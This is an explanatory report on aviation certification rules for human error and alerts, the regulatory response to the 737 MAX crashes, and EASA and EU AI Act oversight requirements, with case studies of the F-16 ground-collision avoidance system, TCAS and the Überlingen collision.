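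The FAA team's 51 recommendations included testing new cockpits for features that lead crews into error, updating the rules on autopilots and alerts, and standardising the location and movement of go-around switches. Design rules at the time treated human performance mainly as a matter of workload. The team also warned that fixing one issue alone could make flying less safe. Rushby's later repairs to an autopilot model had this effect, though only in the model.

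### What an aircraft maker must show

The FAA revised its autopilot rule in 2006. Under the revised rule, an autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot pushes or pulls the controls against it, which directly addresses the Nagoya accident. The autopilot must also show its active and armed modes and any change between them, and the position of a selector switch does not count as showing the mode.

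A broader rule on crew error, 25.1302, took longer. Europe adopted it in 2007 and the United States in 2013, 17 years after the team's report. It covers equipment that pilots use from their seats, and the manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely do their tasks with it, both item by item and in combination. In substance, the rule requires that:

- Controls and information are clear, and pilots can reach and use them as quickly as the task demands.
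- Pilots can tell what effect their actions have had, where safety depends on knowing it.
- The equipment behaves predictably and unambiguously, and lets pilots intervene in a way that suits the task.
- As far as practicable, the equipment helps pilots manage the kinds of error that one can reasonably expect in service.

The last requirement does not cover errors of skill in flying by hand.

The rule on alerts, 25.1322, took its current form in 2010. According to the text quoted by the NTSB, alerts must give the crew information on what is abnormal and what to do, and must be "readily and easily detectable and intelligible", even when several appear together. The rule ranks alerts by urgency. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, while an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings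 and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, and the design must limit false and nuisance alerts.

These rules address many of the faults that researchers had described, but they set no numerical standard for human performance. Engineers work to limits on how often a component may fail, but no comparable figure exists for how often a crew may misread a display. A small trial could not establish one, because even if a dozen or so pilots all made no errors, the true failure rate could still be substantial.

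New rules also reach the fleet slowly. Authorities normally judge a design by the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval, and airliners may fly for decades after they are approved. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012, the year before the US version of 25.1302 took effect.

### The seven recommendations of 2019

After the two 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB concluded that the approval process let manufacturers assume a prompt and correct pilot response without considering every alert that a failure could trigger. It made seven recommendations to the FAA:

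| Number | What the FAA should do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about pilots for the 737 MAX, taking account of all possible alerts, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-approved transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners |
| A-19-12 | Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to check their own processes |
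| A-19-13 | Develop robust methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into the rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions these allow |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that clarify failure indications and show which matter most |
| A-19-16 | Require such tools on transport aircraft |

The case for diagnostic tools is that when one sensor fails, each system that uses its data may produce its own alert, and the crew has to work back to the common cause. After Air France 447, France's BEA had asked for something similar, a dedicated warning when the aircraft's monitoring detects a specific problem. The NTSB notes that the response to that request was rated "partially adequate" when the file closed in February 2019.

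In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that more rigorous methods probably existed by 2019 but that certification did not require them. In its covering letter, the NTSB asked the FAA to reply within 90 days.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which ordered the FAA to carry out recommendations A-19-11 and A-19-12 within a year. The Act also called for safety assessments of significant design changes to use realistic pilot response times, and for an expert review of the assumptions about pilots. From 27 December 2022, it barred the FAA from approving a new type of transport aeroplane unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew set priorities.

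Boeing was still seeking approval for two more versions of the 737 MAX when that deadline arrived. Congress exempted them, on condition that the 737 MAX fleet eventually receives another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for crews to silence false overspeed and stall warnings, such as the false stall warning on Lion Air 610. Neither change adds a system that identifies the underlying fault.

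The FAA has made more progress on individual designs and general guidance than on helping pilots diagnose failures. It tested the revised 737 MAX procedures with airline crews in simulators before clearing the aircraft to return to service in November 2020. In August 2024 it updated its general rule on safety assessments and replaced guidance that dated from 1988. But recommendation A-19-13 calls for validated ways to test pilots' responses, and revising the rule and guidance does not by itself provide them. At the end of 2024, no FAA rule required existing airliners to have the diagnostic tools described in A-19-16.

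### Europe's proposals for AI in aviation

European regulators are now deciding what to require of AI in the cockpit. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 systems help a person gather information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

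FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system made by the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, is roughly Level 1. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes it as helping crews organise information, compare options and see where uncertainty lies. The company intends the pilot to make the decision and to be able to trace the software's reasoning. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment suggests testing whether crews do better with such tools than without them when some of the advice is wrong.

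EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, setting general requirements for technical assurance, human factors and ethics in Level 1 and 2 systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers would have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change. That would prevent a system's behaviour from changing between flights without approval, although a crew could still misunderstand a version that does not change.

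EASA says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough for oversight. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how alerts, explanations, override and training will work, and whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Boeing's incomplete simulator test of MCAS could not have shown whether the role expected of pilots was realistic.

The proposals are not yet final. Ryan reported in September 2026 that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March, but the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work and told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers.

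In June 2026 the agency went further and released a draft concept paper covering Level 3 applications, which could include operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft, describes two forms of oversight for these applications. In one, a remote person steps in only after an alert, and in the other, an independent technical system takes over the monitoring.

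The remote supervisor in the first arrangement would be out of the loop by design. Like drivers, the supervisor would probably need time to catch up after an alert, and a silent failure would produce no alert. Independent automatic oversight avoids the delay, but it requires separate evidence that it will detect faults the main system misses.

### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a general duty of human oversight for high-risk AI. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

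- Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected performance.
- Remain aware of the risk of automation bias.
- Interpret its output correctly.
- Decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output.
- Intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

The list closely matches what human-factors researchers have studied, but each item is harder to achieve than to require. Even experienced airline pilots are unaware of some gaps in their understanding of the automation. People can also be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. The article contains no requirement for how quickly a person must be able to understand and intervene, and some processes cannot be halted safely. Pilots in flight, for example, need a safe way to keep flying when the AI stops.

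The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain EU safety laws.

Article 14 does not apply directly to airliners on either date, because the Act leaves civil aviation to its own regulations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108* reproduces the provision requiring aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". EASA's proposals are meant to do that, so the human-oversight duty will apply in the cockpit through aviation rules, but its form and start date are not yet settled.

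### Letting a fighter pull itself up

Human oversight is possible only when someone has time to exercise it. A fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a hard turn, or who is disoriented and diving at the ground, does not have that time. According to US Air Force figures, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounted for about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, takes control in these cases.

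The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g). It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

A calculation shows how much time automation saves. Suppose that a fighter dives at 45 degrees and 300 metres per second, so it loses 212 metres of height every second. At 5 g, roughly 4 g is left over to curve the flight path upwards:

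*turn radius = v² ÷ 4g = 300² ÷ (4 × 9.81) ≈ 2,300 metres*

*height lost in the pull-up = 2,300 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 670 metres*

A pilot who takes three seconds to notice the danger and react loses another 640 metres in that time, and so needs nearly twice the height to recover. The automatic system does not have this delay, so it can wait until after an attentive pilot would have pulled up. Waiting also keeps it from interrupting deliberate low flying. Its developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, not impeding the pilot second and preventing collisions third, because pilots would switch off a system that kept taking control.

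The cost of a false activation explains why automatic action suits this task better than some others. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss from failing to act and *c* the cost of acting needlessly, it is worth acting when:

*p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c ÷ (c + L)*

If an unnecessary pull-up does a thousandth as much harm as a crash, pulling up is worthwhile once the probability of a crash exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If a mistaken missile launch does as much harm as failing to stop a real attack, launching is worthwhile only when the probability of a real attack exceeds 50 per cent. Patriot's automatic mode was closer to the second case. False activations of MCAS, which pushed the nose down, were also far more dangerous than an unnecessary pull-up.

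The clearest evidence comes from cockpit video that the US Air Force released after an incident in 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft rolled into a steep dive. The instructor, flying another aircraft, called for the student to recover. The F-16's automatic protection system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the system's supporters credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

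The system depends on an accurate position and terrain map, and cannot avoid other aircraft or obstacles missing from the map. It is inactive when the landing gear is down, and it cannot save an aircraft that lacks the speed or height to pull up. A Japanese F-35 that crashed into the Pacific in April 2019 did not yet have the system, and the Japanese air force concluded that its pilot had probably become disoriented.

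### Commands that airline pilots follow

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners gives urgent commands but usually leaves the pilot to fly them. It exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each one will be closest. It announces the traffic first and, if the danger remains, commands a climb or descent. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

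The system allows pilots about five seconds to respond to the first command, which is too short to find out why the other aircraft is there, but they do not need to know. If the command comes 25 seconds before the aircraft would meet, 20 seconds remain for the maneuver. A pilot who then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, gains slightly under 500 feet, because the climb takes a few seconds to build up. Each further second of delay reduces the gain by 25 feet.

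International standards state how far the commands must reduce collisions in a standard set of simulated encounters:

| The other aircraft | Collisions allowed, compared with no system |
|---|---|
| Has no collision-avoidance system | 18% |
| Has the system, but its crew does not respond | 32% |
| Has the system, and its crew responds | 4% |

Protection is therefore eight times better when both crews respond than when only one does. These figures come from simulation, not from accidents in service. They also assume that the crew that does not respond takes no action, but a crew that manoeuvres against its command can do more harm.

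### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 approached each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling the sector alone from two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. Controllers at Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

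The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his own instruction and the crew continued down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The two aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

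Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If either had stayed level while the other descended, they would have passed about that far apart. The automatic command was sound as long as both crews followed it, but it helped cause the collision once one crew followed the controller instead. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered, and TCAS had no information about his instruction.

German investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew had followed his instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. They also criticised contradictory rules and manuals, and an air traffic service that tolerated one controller working alone at night. In a Japanese near miss in January 2001, one crew had already followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while the other crew followed its TCAS advisory to descend. About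 100 people were hurt in the last-second manoeuvres.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts the controller. The version of TCAS in use at Überlingen had failed to reverse its commands when one aircraft did not cooperate, and engineers later improved the software's ability to do so. They also replaced the spoken command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had misunderstood, with "Level off, level off". In 2009 Airbus introduced an autopilot mode that flies the commands itself, first on the A380. This removes the delay in the pilot's response, but both aircraft must still cooperate.

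TCAS also cannot coordinate with an aircraft it does not detect. In September 2006, a business jet collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil, killing all 154 people aboard the 737. The business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting without the crew noticing, and the only sign was a small message on a display. TCAS also withholds its climb and descent commands near the ground, where they could be dangerous. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided at low altitude in Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's crew had received a traffic announcement but no command.

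### Counting saves and prevented surprises

After an automatic pull-up, investigators can use the aircraft's recorded speed, height and attitude to calculate where it would have hit the ground without the system. If the pilot was unconscious, there is little doubt that the pilot would not have recovered in time. It is harder to tell whether a TCAS command prevented a collision, because many of the aircraft that receive one would have missed each other anyway.

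A surprise that a better display prevents leaves no such record. The pilot reads the mode correctly and the flight continues as usual. To find the benefit, researchers have to compare rates, and the accidents are too rare for that. Suppose that aircraft approved under the crew-error rule make two million flights a year, and that the older design standard would have produced one accident from mode confusion per ten million flights. That is 0.2 accidents a year, or two in a decade. Even if the rule had no effect at all, there would still be a 14 per cent chance of a decade without one:

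*e⁻² ≈ 0.14*

A clean record for ten years would be weak evidence that an approval rule works, while even the first save by an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in late 2014, could be strong evidence that the system saved one pilot and one aircraft. This difference favours automatic protection in any comparison based on counted successes, especially if it leaves out needless activations and accidents like Überlingen. It could also affect regulatory approval. According to mefby's summary, EASA's draft would let an AI system that demonstrably improves safety qualify for a slightly less demanding level of assurance, and that improvement will be easier to demonstrate if the system records its saves.

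The FAA team recognised the problem in 1996 and asked for ways to measure errors intercepted and accidents prevented, and for wider use of the smaller events that precede accidents. Cockpit observers could provide such a measure. If crews mishandle modes on 5 per cent of flights in older designs and 4 per cent in newer ones, researchers would need to observe about 6,700 flights of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The FAA-industry working group of 2013 had records from 9,155 observed flights, so a study of that size is feasible, although airlines would have to use the same standards and account for differences in routes, training and experience.
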